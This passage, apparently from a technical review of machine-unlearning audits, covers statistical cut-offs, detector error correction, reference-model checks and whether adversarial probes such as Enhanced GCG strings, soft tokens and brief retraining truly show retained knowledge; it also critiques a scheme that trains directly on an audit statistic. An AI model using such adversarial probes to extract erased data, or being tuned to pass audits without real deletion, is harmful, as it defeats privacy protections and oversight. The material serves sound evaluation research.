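Tang and colleagues find that when people ask for the deletion of up to a tenth of the training data, κ is at least about 0.2 for the most exposed record. If an audit's error rates are both 5%, β is then at least 0.18. If the odds of membership were even beforehand, the auditor could guess right 59% of the time. Catching subtler cheating requires a higher β. In one of their simulations, the developer had carried out 90% of the update and κ was 2.96 for the chosen record. The formula caps κ at 1, so the same error rates imply a β of at least 0.9, or a correct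 guess 95% of the time.

Most retained records have a κ close to zero. The loss falls on a few people whose records resemble the deleted ones, and it shrinks as more records are deleted. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, which are not convex. Tang and colleagues tested two kinds of network on shopping records and small images and report that the tension persists, though without the clean curve they found for simpler models. Their auditor sees probabilities, so an auditor who gets only finished text or images presumably learns less from each query.

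If more testing follows an inconclusive verdict, the cost of that verdict should include the privacy loss from the testing. If this raises the cost from 1 to 3, the limits on P move from 1% and 90% to 3% and 70%, and the auditor should settle more cases with the data already in hand. An auditor who stops at "inconclusive" and sends no more queries causes no further privacy loss. This is also a reason to prefer auditors with a duty of confidentiality, because the harm depends on what they do with the answers.

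### What "insignificant" means in law

EU data protection law does not give regulators a numerical cut-off that would replace these calculations. The closest thing is the test for an anonymous model in the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, which requires the likelihood of extracting personal data to be "insignificant for any data subject" but puts no number on "insignificant".

It takes the word from the EU's Court of Justice. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the court considered the risk of identification insignificant if identifying someone is illegal or would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. An auditor can't convert that effort into a percentage without deciding how hard someone would try.

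Suppose a determined person might reasonably send 1,000 queries about the claimant. If a 1% chance of success over the whole attack is insignificant, the leakage probability per query must be below about 0.001%, and clearing the model takes about 300,000 clean outputs. If the 1% applies to each query instead, 299 clean outputs are enough, but the person would be almost certain to succeed against a model just under the limit. Using one in a million instead of 1% as the insignificant chance would change both sample sizes.

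The Opinion does narrow the choice in other ways. The phrase "for any data subject" rules out averaging over people, so a model that retains the data of even one person in 20 is not anonymous. The assessment should consider direct access to the model as well as queries, so a verdict of no vulnerability based only on queries isn't enough to show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB also lets authorities ask for different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can reach. This fits the exposure calculation, because more people can attack a public model, and in more ways.

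According to the Opinion, good results against well-known attacks are evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documentation that the anonymity measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer who claims anonymity is therefore in a weak position after an inconclusive audit, even if nobody has found a leak.

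The law determines who carries the burden of proof and whose data matter, but it sets no numerical limit, so an auditor who writes "below the legal limit of 0.1%" has made that number up.

### Cut-offs chosen by habit

Researchers choose most published cut-offs because the values are round or because others have used them before, rather than taking them from any of these sources. Examples are the 0.05 cut-off for TOFU's forget quality and the band of 0.45 to 0.55 for the AUC.

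*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* uses a cut-off to decide whether an attack succeeded against models that had unlearned two of TOFU's fictitious authors. The researchers asked each model 40 questions in eight styles of adversarial prompt. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time on models altered with four unlearning methods, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning.

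The 0.2 is a threshold on a detector score, so it affects every leakage rate that the auditor then compares with the verdict cut-offs. Angell and colleagues instead count an output as harmful at a score of 0.75 or more from a different judge, and the TOFU study itself switches to a word overlap of 0.3 for questions in other languages.

As a check, one of the researchers labelled ten of the responses without seeing their scores and found full or partial leaks in six. Readers can use the published scores to test other cut-offs on these ten.

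| Score cut-off | Responses counted as leaks | Real leaks missed | False alarms | Agreement with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 10 |

On this small sample, 0.2 does as well as any other round number. But the number of responses counted as leaks falls from ten to one as the cut-off rises, and no sensible cut-off would fix one of the errors. A response that invented professions for an author's parents scored 0.739, higher than five of the six real leaks. The researchers picked the ten responses by hand to cover a range of cases, so the counts don't show the rate among all 1,280.

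The study's finding that these models still reveal erased facts would probably hold under a different cut-off, although the paper gives no results for other values. Each method produced 320 responses, and even the least leaky model had 233 that scored above 0.2. Under leakage cut-offs of 1% and 5%, 24 leaks in 320 would be enough for "vulnerability found", if one treats the responses as a random sample. That verdict would change only if more than 200 of the 233 no longer counted as leaks. If the judge were wrong about half of them, over 100 would remain.

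The comparison with the original model is less reliable. A stricter cut-off would lower the 87.5% and the other rates, possibly by different amounts. If the unlearned models mostly give vague half-answers that score just above 0.2, while the original model gives full answers that score near 1, a cut-off of 0.5 would lower the unlearned models' rates far more and make unlearning look much more successful than it does now. The researchers call for calibrating the 0.2 cut-off on a larger random sample with several annotators.

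### Publishing the verdict at several cut-offs

An auditor can deal with much of this by publishing a sensitivity table, which shows how the verdict changes with the cut-off. Here is one for the insurers' model, with no leaks in 3,000 outputs.

| Source of the cut-off | Lower cut-off | Clean outputs needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 1% | 299 | No vulnerability |
| Costs of 100, 10 and 1, with even odds that the model leaks at 1% or never | P below 1% | 458 | No vulnerability |
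| One leak in 2,000 queries about the claim | 0.05% | 6,000 | Inconclusive |
| "Insignificant", read as a 1% chance in 1,000 attempts | 0.001% | 300,000 | Inconclusive |
| One leak in a million queries | 0.0001% | 3 million | Inconclusive |

The leakage cut-offs differ by a factor of 10,000, so the developer and the claimant could each pick a row that supports their side. If both saw the whole table, they would at least be arguing about how many leaks are tolerable and how hard an attacker would try, which are better questions than whether the model "passed".

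An auditor can add rows for other leakage cut-offs without using a stricter confidence level, because there is still only one upper bound, computed from one count, and comparing it with five cut-offs doesn't make it less reliable. Each new cut-off on the detector score, however, produces a new count and a new bound. An auditor who uses five score cut-offs therefore needs 99% bounds, just as for five planned looks at the results.

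For score cut-offs, the table should also have columns for the original model and, if there is one, the retrained reference. These show whether unlearning made a difference at each cut-off. Publishing the raw scores is even better, because readers can then check cut-offs the auditor didn't think of.

### Fixing the cut-offs before the test

An audit with a sensitivity table still needs a main cut-off, because somebody has to act on one verdict. That cut-off must be on record before anyone sees a result. In the insurers' example, the upper bound was 0.0998%. An auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing that figure could pick 0.1%, which looks like a natural limit, and the model would narrowly pass.

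The detector's cut-off in the TOFU study could also be adjusted to fit the scores after the fact. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1895 would catch the one real leak it missed, which scored 0.190, and still exclude a wrong answer that scored 0.189. Agreement with the human would rise to eight responses in ten. But nobody would have picked 0.1895 in advance, and there is no reason to expect it to do better than 0.2 on the next ten responses.

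Medical researchers handle this by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. An auditor could likewise deposit a dated plan with the regulator or a public registry. The plan would name the main leakage cut-offs and the score cut-off, the alternatives for the sensitivity table, and the number of outputs. It would also name the prior and the weight given to each type of error if the verdict depends on them. If a fault in the detector forces a change to the plan after the auditor has seen the results, the auditor reports the verdict under both the old plan and the new one.

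The prompts should be kept from the developer before the audit, because a developer who has read them can train the model to pass. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character. After the audit, the regulator can check the file against the hash to confirm that the prompts weren't changed.

Registering a cut-off stops people from moving it, but doesn't make it reasonable. An auditor could register a 10% cut-off and clear a model that leaks in one output out of fifteen. The plan should therefore show how the cut-off was calculated, including the tolerated leaks and expected queries, so that the claimant can dispute them before anyone knows which answer would help her.

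## Whether the measurement is accurate enough for the cut-offs

A 1% cut-off is useful only if the audit can distinguish a model that leaks in 1% of its outputs from one that never leaks. Confidence bounds account for sampling error, but they assume that the detector catches every leak and flags nothing else. Audits that compare a model with a reference also assume that the reference shows how a model without the data would behave. The error from either assumption can be larger than the gap between the cut-offs. Auditors can check for this by running the audit on models whose true status is known.

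### Correcting for detector error

Let p be the true leakage probability. The detector flags a leak with probability s, its sensitivity, and flags a harmless output with probability f, its false-positive rate. On average, the share of outputs it flags is

r = s · p + f · (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

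Suppose the detector flags 4% of outputs, its false-positive rate is 3% and its sensitivity is 90%. The corrected leakage probability is then 1.1%. In a test of 3,000 outputs, about 31 of the 120 flagged outputs would be real leaks and 89 false alarms. The next table keeps the flagged share and the sensitivity fixed and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Corrected leakage probability |
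|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% |
| 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 1.1% |
| 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 0% |

An error of half a percentage point in f can move the model across the 1% cut-off. Sensitivity matters much less here. As s rises from 80% to 100%, the corrected rate falls only from 1.3% to 1.0%. Sensitivity matters more when the detector flags nothing. If a detector has no false positives but misses 40% of leaks, an auditor needs 498 outputs without a flag, instead of 299, to show that the leak rate is below 1%.

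A single accuracy figure isn't enough for the correction, because it combines false positives and false negatives. The image classifier that Moon and colleagues used was right 83.2% of the time. If it was equally reliable on both kinds of image, it would flag 16.8% of the images from a model that never leaks.

### Estimating the detector's errors

To estimate f and s, people label a set of outputs without seeing the detector's decisions. The share of harmless outputs that the detector flags estimates f, and the share of leaks that it flags estimates s. Both estimates have sampling error, which has to go into the bounds. With n test outputs, m₀ labelled harmless outputs and m₁ labelled leaks, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

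[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

They add small-sample adjustments, which the following figures leave out. With 3,000 test outputs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the 95% upper bound in the example is 4.4% and the lower bound is zero. With 3,000 labelled harmless outputs, the upper bound is about 2.0% and the lower bound is about 0.25%, so the result is still inconclusive.

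With this detector, an audit would need about 2,100 test outputs and another 2,100 labelled harmless ones to have a 50% chance of returning "no vulnerability", even for a model that never leaks.

The formula also shows which outputs to label. When leaks are rare, nearly all the uncertainty about the detector comes from its false positives. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten leaks and ten harmless outputs as a pilot, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups to make the interval as short as possible. In the example, the best split is about 49 harmless outputs for every leak.

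Having a person check every flagged output, which means 120 pictures in the example, is often less work. If the person confirms 31 of them and the detector's sensitivity really is 90%, the bounds narrow to 0.8% and 1.5%. The false-positive rate then no longer matters, but the auditor still needs an estimate of the leaks the detector missed.

*VisualErase* (2026), which introduces an erasure method, shows how much a manual check can change the measured success rate. An automatic face detector gave success rates of 4%, 4% and 8% for three attacks on a generator that had unlearned the singer Taylor Swift. The researchers looked at all eight flagged pictures and recognised her in none of them. They still published the uncorrected rates so that others could reproduce them. But they were judging their own method, and an audit should give the manual check to people who have no stake in the result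 and don't know which model made each picture.

### What a detector threshold changes

A higher threshold on the detector score produces fewer false positives but misses more leaks. To reduce false positives, Xue and colleagues accept a detection from their vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) only if its confidence is at least 80%.

Readers can't tell from a detection threshold of 80% alone how it affects the reported rate. Suppose an auditor's labelled images show that a threshold of 50% gives a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 6%, while a threshold of 80% gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the model really leaks in 2% of its outputs, the detector will flag 7.8% of them at the lower threshold and 2.6% at the higher one. With 3,000 outputs and cut-offs of 1% and 5%, the uncorrected verdict would be "vulnerability found"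 at the lower threshold and "inconclusive" at the higher one. Correcting for sensitivity and false positives gives a rate of 2% at both thresholds.

The threshold's effect matters most when a result is near a cut-off. Xue and colleagues' agents got 20% of images flagged on a model that had unlearned Mickey Mouse, and that model would probably still be found vulnerable with a moderately different threshold. When a test flags only one image in a hundred, the same change may alter the verdict.

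Published thresholds vary a lot, even for the same detector. Researchers who erase nudity from image generators often use NudeNet, a program that looks for exposed body parts and scores each detection. The threshold is 0.45 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), 0.6 in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) and 0.7 in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026). *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower thresholds gave too many false positives.

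*GEM* (2026) counts an image as unsafe at a threshold of 0.6, but blacks out body parts in the printed pictures at a threshold of 0.2 to spare readers distress. Some images that count as safe therefore appear with black boxes on them.

Which body parts count as exposed may matter as much as the threshold. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure* counts four kinds of exposure, all of the genitals, anus or female breasts. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine, including bare feet, armpits and bellies, so it can count a picture of someone in swimwear as a leak. The rule can also differ within one paper. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models* counts an art style as present if it is among a classifier's top ten guesses, but counts four of its object categories only if they are the top guess.

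Changing the detector can have an even larger effect. *TEA* (2026) ran two detectors on the same images, which FLUX.1-dev generated before any erasure. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, rated 11.5% as unsafe. After erasure, LlavaGuard's rate fell well below 1% on that set, but on another set it fell only from 46.8% to 16.5%.

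The researchers found false positives among the images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure, and suspect that FLUX's realistic skin texture causes them. They kept NudeNet as their main detector so they could compare their results with earlier work. That is reasonable for ranking methods but a poor basis for a verdict. LlavaGuard's lower rate isn't necessarily the right one either, because LlavaGuard may miss leaks or apply a stricter definition of nudity.

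Human labels are needed to determine which detector is more accurate. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of a nudity detector on images chosen to be easy, using 300 from each source and checking six body-part categories in each image. The detector still missed obvious nudity and flagged nudity that wasn't there, and its overall success rate was low even under lenient marking.

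A low flag rate can also mean that the generator is broken. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* warns that if erasure makes a model's images collapse into noise, the detector will find nothing to flag. As with text models, auditors need to check that the model is still useful as well as measure its leak rate.

### Error rates that do not carry over

Labelling is expensive, so auditors will want to measure a detector's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works, even if leaks are much rarer in the new model's outputs, as long as the error rates depend only on whether an output is a leak.

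*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the case where the judge's errors also depend on which model produced the output. The correction divides by J = s − f, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so an error in f matters more when J is small. An error of one percentage point in f shifts the corrected rate by about 1.1 points at J = 0.87 and by about 11 points at J = 0.09.

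Fiedler had language models mark other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led, in one comparison, to the more accurate model being ranked below the less accurate one with high confidence. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

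This is a serious risk for unlearning audits, although Fiedler didn't study them. If the auditor measures a detector's sensitivity on the original model, the test images are clear pictures of Mickey Mouse. After partial erasure, the generator may produce a vague creature with round ears, which is harder to classify, so the detector's sensitivity will probably be lower than the auditor thinks. The auditor can estimate the false-positive rate by labelling outputs from the audited model, but a well-unlearned model produces too few leaks to estimate sensitivity. For that, the auditor can label faint and distorted leaks from versions of the model at earlier stages of the unlearning.

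### Testing a metric on known models

Some unlearning metrics give the whole model a score instead of detecting leaks one by one. *OpenUnlearning* tests such metrics on 60 small language models. Thirty were trained on the facts to be forgotten, in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and the other thirty on similar texts without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts.

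ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer, reached an AUC of 0.79. This means that for a random pair of models, one from each group, ROUGE ranks the model without the knowledge above the model with it about 21% of the time, so no cut-off can separate the groups without errors. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used the same design to compare 20 metrics and ranked its own first. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

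For each metric, *OpenUnlearning* then chooses the cut-off that classifies the most of these models correctly. This is much better than choosing a round number, because it relies on models whose status is known. But it treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, and a regulator may consider one worse than the other. The control groups are also small. Even if a cut-off misclassified none of the 30 ignorant models, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

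### When the reference fails its own test

An audit with exact scores can still be wrong if it relies on an unsuitable comparison. Gulati and Wunder found a clear case in membership inference, where an AUC near 0.5 is supposed to mean that a model has forgotten the data.

They paired each of two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each of two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books). For each pairing, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 records, 200 of which were to be forgotten, and retrained from the same starting point on the other 800. They did this three times, with different random seeds.

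Gulati and Wunder's membership score is the model's loss on a record, which measures how badly it predicts the text, divided by the loss before fine-tuning. The AUC measures how well this score separates the forgotten records from 300 comparison records that were never used for fine-tuning. The retrained model has seen neither group in fine-tuning, so its AUC should be near 0.5. They included a comparison in the audit only if the retrained model's average AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55.

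| Collection | Retrained Llama | Retrained Qwen | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 | Yes |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 | No |

An audit without this check would have failed the retrained BookMIA models, even though they were never fine-tuned on the forgotten records. It could also have counted a score of 0.5 in an unlearning method's favor, although that is far from the value retraining produces.

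The likely cause is a mismatch between the two groups of records. BookMIA labels passages by whether they were probably in the base model's original training data. The forgotten records all came from the group labelled as probably in that data and the comparison records from the group labelled as probably not, so the score partly separated two kinds of book. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records for Qwen with unused ones from the same group as the forgotten records, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

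They made this repair after seeing the problem and tried it on only one of the two BookMIA pairings, so it doesn't prove that every use of BookMIA is flawed. Every scored BookMIA passage also hit the length limit, while almost none of the abstracts did, which could explain some of the difference between the collections.

Measuring the AUC only before fine-tuning would have taken less compute, but it would have missed the mismatch. The AUC at that point was 0.460 on BookMIA and 0.463 on ArxivMIA, and both values look fine. The mismatch appeared only after the models were trained on the retained records.

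### Gulati and Wunder's criteria and verdicts

Once a comparison is admitted, an unlearned model has to meet all of these requirements.

| Criterion | Measurement | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | AUC for forgotten against comparison records | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Targeted change | Change in loss on forgotten records, as a share of the change that retraining causes | At least 0.50 |
| No collateral change | Change in loss on retained records, on the same scale | Between −0.20 and 0.20 |
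| Utility | Increase in perplexity on retained and on held-out text | At most 10% each |
| Valid run | Loss during unlearning | Always finite, never above 20 for a batch |

Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text. A method passes if the models from all seeds pass, fails if they all fail, and is otherwise inconclusive.

The researchers also measured how much the loss changes when nothing is deleted. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random choices gave a targeted change of almost exactly zero. A routine update on 200 fresh records gave 0.132 on ArxivMIA and 0.063 on BookMIA. A routine update alone can therefore produce about a quarter of the required 0.50.

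They tested three families of unlearning methods. GA+GD alternates between making the model worse on the forgotten records and training it on the retained ones. NPO-RT penalises the forgotten records less aggressively. SCRUB trains a copy to match the original model's outputs on retained records and differ from them on forgotten ones. On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained models passed every criterion with all three seeds, but no configuration of any unlearning method passed.

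The membership criterion alone would have given a different answer, because four of the seven strengths of GA+GD had an average AUC inside the band. All four reached it by badly damaging the model's ability to write. Average perplexity on retained text rose to about 13 times its previous value at the mildest of these settings and to about 49 million times at the worst.

Averaging across seeds would also have been misleading. One milder setting met the targeted-change and utility requirements on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none met the membership requirement.

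### How much the three-seed rule can show

The all-or-nothing rule prevents a good run from offsetting a bad one, which is sensible because a developer releases a single model, not an average. But three runs are too few to judge a method reliably. If a method passes all three, its true pass rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

Adding seeds can make an inconclusive verdict more likely under the rule. A method that passes with 90% of seeds has a 73% chance of a "pass" verdict with three seeds but only a 35% chance with ten, and nearly all the remaining results are inconclusive. More data should usually make inconclusive verdicts rarer, as it does under the rule with two cut-offs when the leak rate lies clearly outside the gap. An auditor could avoid the problem by setting cut-offs on the share of seeds that pass, but would then need many more than three seeds.

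Gulati and Wunder call the band of 0.45 to 0.55 an engineering tolerance, not a statistical equivalence test. An equivalence test with the same band would be much stricter, because the whole 90% interval around the AUC would have to fit inside it. With 200 forgotten and 300 comparison records, that interval extends about 0.043 on each side of an AUC near 0.5, so a single model would pass only with an AUC between about 0.493 and 0.507. The retrained Llama models, at 0.474, would fail with that many records but pass with about 800 in each group.

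The thresholds were fixed after exploratory work but before the confirmatory runs, so they couldn't be fitted to the final results. But the study covers only two small models, one resource-efficient fine-tuning method and one membership score. Retraining also took 150 steps, compared with 186 for the original fine-tuning, so the reference reflects slightly shorter training as well as the missing records. The failures are therefore evidence against the tested configurations, not against the three families in general. The case for checking the reference is stronger, because a test is unsound if even one model that was really retrained without the records fails it.

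### Auditors who cannot retrain

Gulati and Wunder propose retraining a limited number of models to validate the audit. They don't expect anyone to retrain for every deletion request, since a developer who can do that can simply release the retrained model. They say that an evaluator who can't retrain even a limited number of models can't offer the same level of evidence.

One substitute is to compare the model before and after unlearning. In Gulati and Wunder's tests on retrained models, the change in loss identified the deleted records almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. But they project that with 100 retained records for every deleted one, only 37% to 79% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would actually be deleted records. This is the false-positive problem again, since even a small f produces many false alarms when true cases are rare.

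Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, base a scheme on such a comparison. They call a model auditable if its provider can separate the records it was asked to delete from those it kept. The provider computes how much less likely each answer has become since the unlearning, averaged over its words, and reports the AUC. Several existing methods left little evidence by this measure. For example, simple gradient ascent scored 0.62 on the largest TOFU forget set with an eight-billion-parameter model.

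Tiwary and colleagues' remedy has two parts, GapWiden and GapVeil. GapWiden trains the unlearned model further until the words of the deleted answers are on average about 400 times less likely than before, while keeping the retained answers as likely as they were. This raised the score for gradient ascent to 1.00, but it also made the deleted records easier for outsiders to spot. GapVeil therefore controls what users see. The *original* model drafts each answer. If the draft is much less likely under the unlearned model than under the original, the system discards it, blocks its words and drafts another.

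This is weak evidence of deletion. GapWiden trains directly on the audit's statistic, so a high score mainly shows that the provider trained for it. The original model still generates every answer, and the system filters the effects of the deleted records without removing what the model learned from them from its parameters.

An outside observer can also verify almost nothing about the scheme, because only the provider holds both models and users have to trust its figures. Tiwary and colleagues deliberately separate the provider's measurement from what an outsider can learn, which they count as leakage and try to minimise. An outsider who sees only ordinary answers can't tell whether a model never had the data or still retains it without revealing it, even if the model was honestly retrained. The scheme could still help a regulator with access to both models, if the regulator chose a statistic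 that the provider hadn't trained on.

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose a criterion that needs only the released model and the original data. The auditor compares the model's behaviour on the retained records with its behaviour on a mixture of retained and forgotten records. If the two are nearly indistinguishable, the model reveals little specific to the forgotten records. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under conditions on the model's accuracy and smoothness, this near-indistinguishability is necessary and sufficient for the model to behave like a retrained one. Their data-deletion experiments use tabular data and images of handwritten digits.

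The criterion is easy to meet when few people ask for deletion, because forgotten records are then a small share of the mixture. If they make up 1% of it, the probabilities of any behaviour can differ by at most one percentage point, even if the model reproduces every forgotten record. The tolerance therefore has to shrink with the share of forgotten records. Comparing forgotten records directly with retained ones would avoid this problem, but it could bring back the mismatch that made BookMIA unreliable.

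A developer that plans ahead can supply better controls. Before training, it can write pairs of invented records and randomly choose one from each pair to include in the training data. The records left out come from the same source as those included, and the model has certainly never seen them, so they can serve as controls without any retraining. For an existing model, the developer can fine-tune a copy on invented records and then unlearn them. This takes little compute, but knowledge added by a short fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so successful unlearning on the copy is weaker evidence.

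### A calibration procedure

An auditor can combine these checks before testing the model in question:

1. Collect controls. The original model is known to leak, and partly unlearned versions supply fainter leaks. A retrained model, or any model tested on invented records it never saw, provides the clean cases.
2. Have people label outputs from all of them without knowing which model produced what. Estimate the sensitivity and false-positive rate at several detector thresholds, then fix one threshold.
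3. Make test batches with known leak rates on both sides of the cut-offs. For cut-offs of 1% and 5%, a batch of 3,000 outputs could contain 15 leaks (0.5%) or 210 (7%). The original model may leak most of the time, so catching it says little about whether the audit works at 1%.
4. Run the complete audit on fresh batches, including the correction and the verdict rule. If the audit also uses a membership score, check that the retrained models come out near 0.5.
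5. Go on to the real model only if the clean controls never get "vulnerability found" and the leaking ones never get "no vulnerability". Otherwise, repair the audit and repeat the check with new controls.
6. After the real test, have people check every flagged output and a random sample of the rest, in case the detector behaves differently on this model.

The number of controls limits what the fifth step can prove. If three clean controls produce no false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%. It would take 59 clean controls with no false alarm to bring that limit below 5%. Retraining 59 large models is not feasible, though it is easy to generate 59 batches of outputs from one retrained model. Those batches test the detector and the verdict rule repeatedly, but they test the reference only once.

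## Whether a recovered concept proves that erasure failed

A verdict of "vulnerability found" can be wrong even when the auditor can produce the leaked text or picture as evidence, because the probe may have supplied the content. A detector may correctly identify Mickey Mouse in an output, for example, when the probe told the model what he looks like. Similarly, if an auditor tells a language model that the bus to Hel now runs as route 669 and then asks for the number, any competent model will answer 669, including one that never saw the article.

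Published tests contain milder versions of this problem. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) places text before each question to see whether it helps an unlearned model recover lost knowledge. The text comes from the material to be forgotten, the retained material or Wikipedia. A model that answers correctly after a Wikipedia article that doesn't mention the fact has probably retained it, but one that answers correctly after a passage from the forgotten material may only have read the answer there. *GONE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for unlearning facts, filters out any question that contains the answer word for word, but this can't catch a hint that narrows the answer down without stating it.

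### Prompts with room for the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that many published recoveries are open to this doubt. One probe they examined, Enhanced GCG, automatically searches for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer a question correctly when the string is placed before it. In earlier work by other researchers, the string had 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the search used fewer than ten sample questions. With this string, an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

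Each token is one of about 32,000, so it can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits of information, and the whole string can carry about 1,500. The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so each answer takes 2 bits. The answers to 55% of the questions take about 1,430 bits, so the string could hold every answer the model got right. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, and by a standard formula from information theory, about 380 bits are enough to raise accuracy from there to 55%.

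A string long enough to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search used the answers to fewer than ten questions, which amount to at most 20 bits. Any other answers in the string would have had to come from the original model, which the search also used.

Feng and colleagues therefore tested whether such a string can add knowledge. They trained a copy of a small language model on the biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to search for a string on that copy. When they placed the string before the same test for the original model, which had not been trained on the test, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as a sign that the string added knowledge. But the original model already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the string may have helped it use existing knowledge of biology. Running the same test on a model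 with no knowledge of biology would separate the two explanations.

A recovery is convincing when the secret contains many more bits than the auditor's choice of prompt could supply. A three-digit route number contains about 10 bits, so a single freely chosen token can hold it. But in Feng and Stiller's audit, the auditor could only pick from a fixed list of 4,096 prompts, so the choice conveyed at most 12 bits. A 16-character secret would contain 53 bits even if it consisted only of random digits. If one of those prompts brings out the whole secret, the model almost certainly contained it.

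### Retraining as a probe

Auditors can also test for retained knowledge by briefly retraining the unlearned model on a few examples and seeing whether the rest returns. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, then 62.4% after training on five examples from the retained material, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't teach a model that much biology, so this is strong evidence that it had kept most of its knowledge.

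Recovery after retraining on a larger set is weaker evidence that erasure failed. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author, and trained the language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it could not have already learned anything about these authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly, although learning facts about one invented author should not help a model answer questions about another.

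They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. They don't identify these correlations, but the correct options may share a style that a model can learn to spot. An auditor who retrained an unlearned model on the same questions could see a similar rise and wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed.

### Recovery in one format only

The result can also depend on how the model has to answer. With an Enhanced GCG string in place, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. If the string had restored the model's knowledge of biology, the second score should have risen too.

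The format can change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues used another test, which searches for the shortest prompt that produces the correct answer and counts a success if that prompt is short enough. They applied it to the original Zephyr-7B language model and to versions altered with RMU or NPO. When the model only had to choose among four letters, both methods lowered the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to be more probable than any other token, both lowered it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate but NPO raised it above that of the original model.

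An auditor who doesn't know the format of the data used for unlearning may also miss retained knowledge, because retraining generally restored knowledge with fewer examples when they were in that format.

Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible (minimal information injection) and cover the ways people will actually use the model (downstream task awareness). They recommend that auditors disclose an "injection budget", report leakage across several formats, and treat a positive result from a memorisation test as strong evidence but a negative one as inconclusive. They admit that their measures of added information are crude. Their experiments also cover only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, so they show that these tests can mislead but not how often.

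### Soft tokens and the never-trained model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can replace some of the words in a prompt with soft tokens, which are lists of numbers, and automatically adjust these numbers until the model produces a chosen text. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method reveals anything about what a model has retained.

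One experiment measured how many soft tokens it took to make a model answer TOFU's questions correctly. The models were two versions of Llama before any training on TOFU, the same models after that training, and copies altered with seven unlearning methods. If the probe measures retained knowledge, the models never trained on TOFU should need more soft tokens than the trained ones.

| Model | Average soft tokens, Llama 2 | Average soft tokens, Llama 3 |
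|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Seven unlearned versions | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

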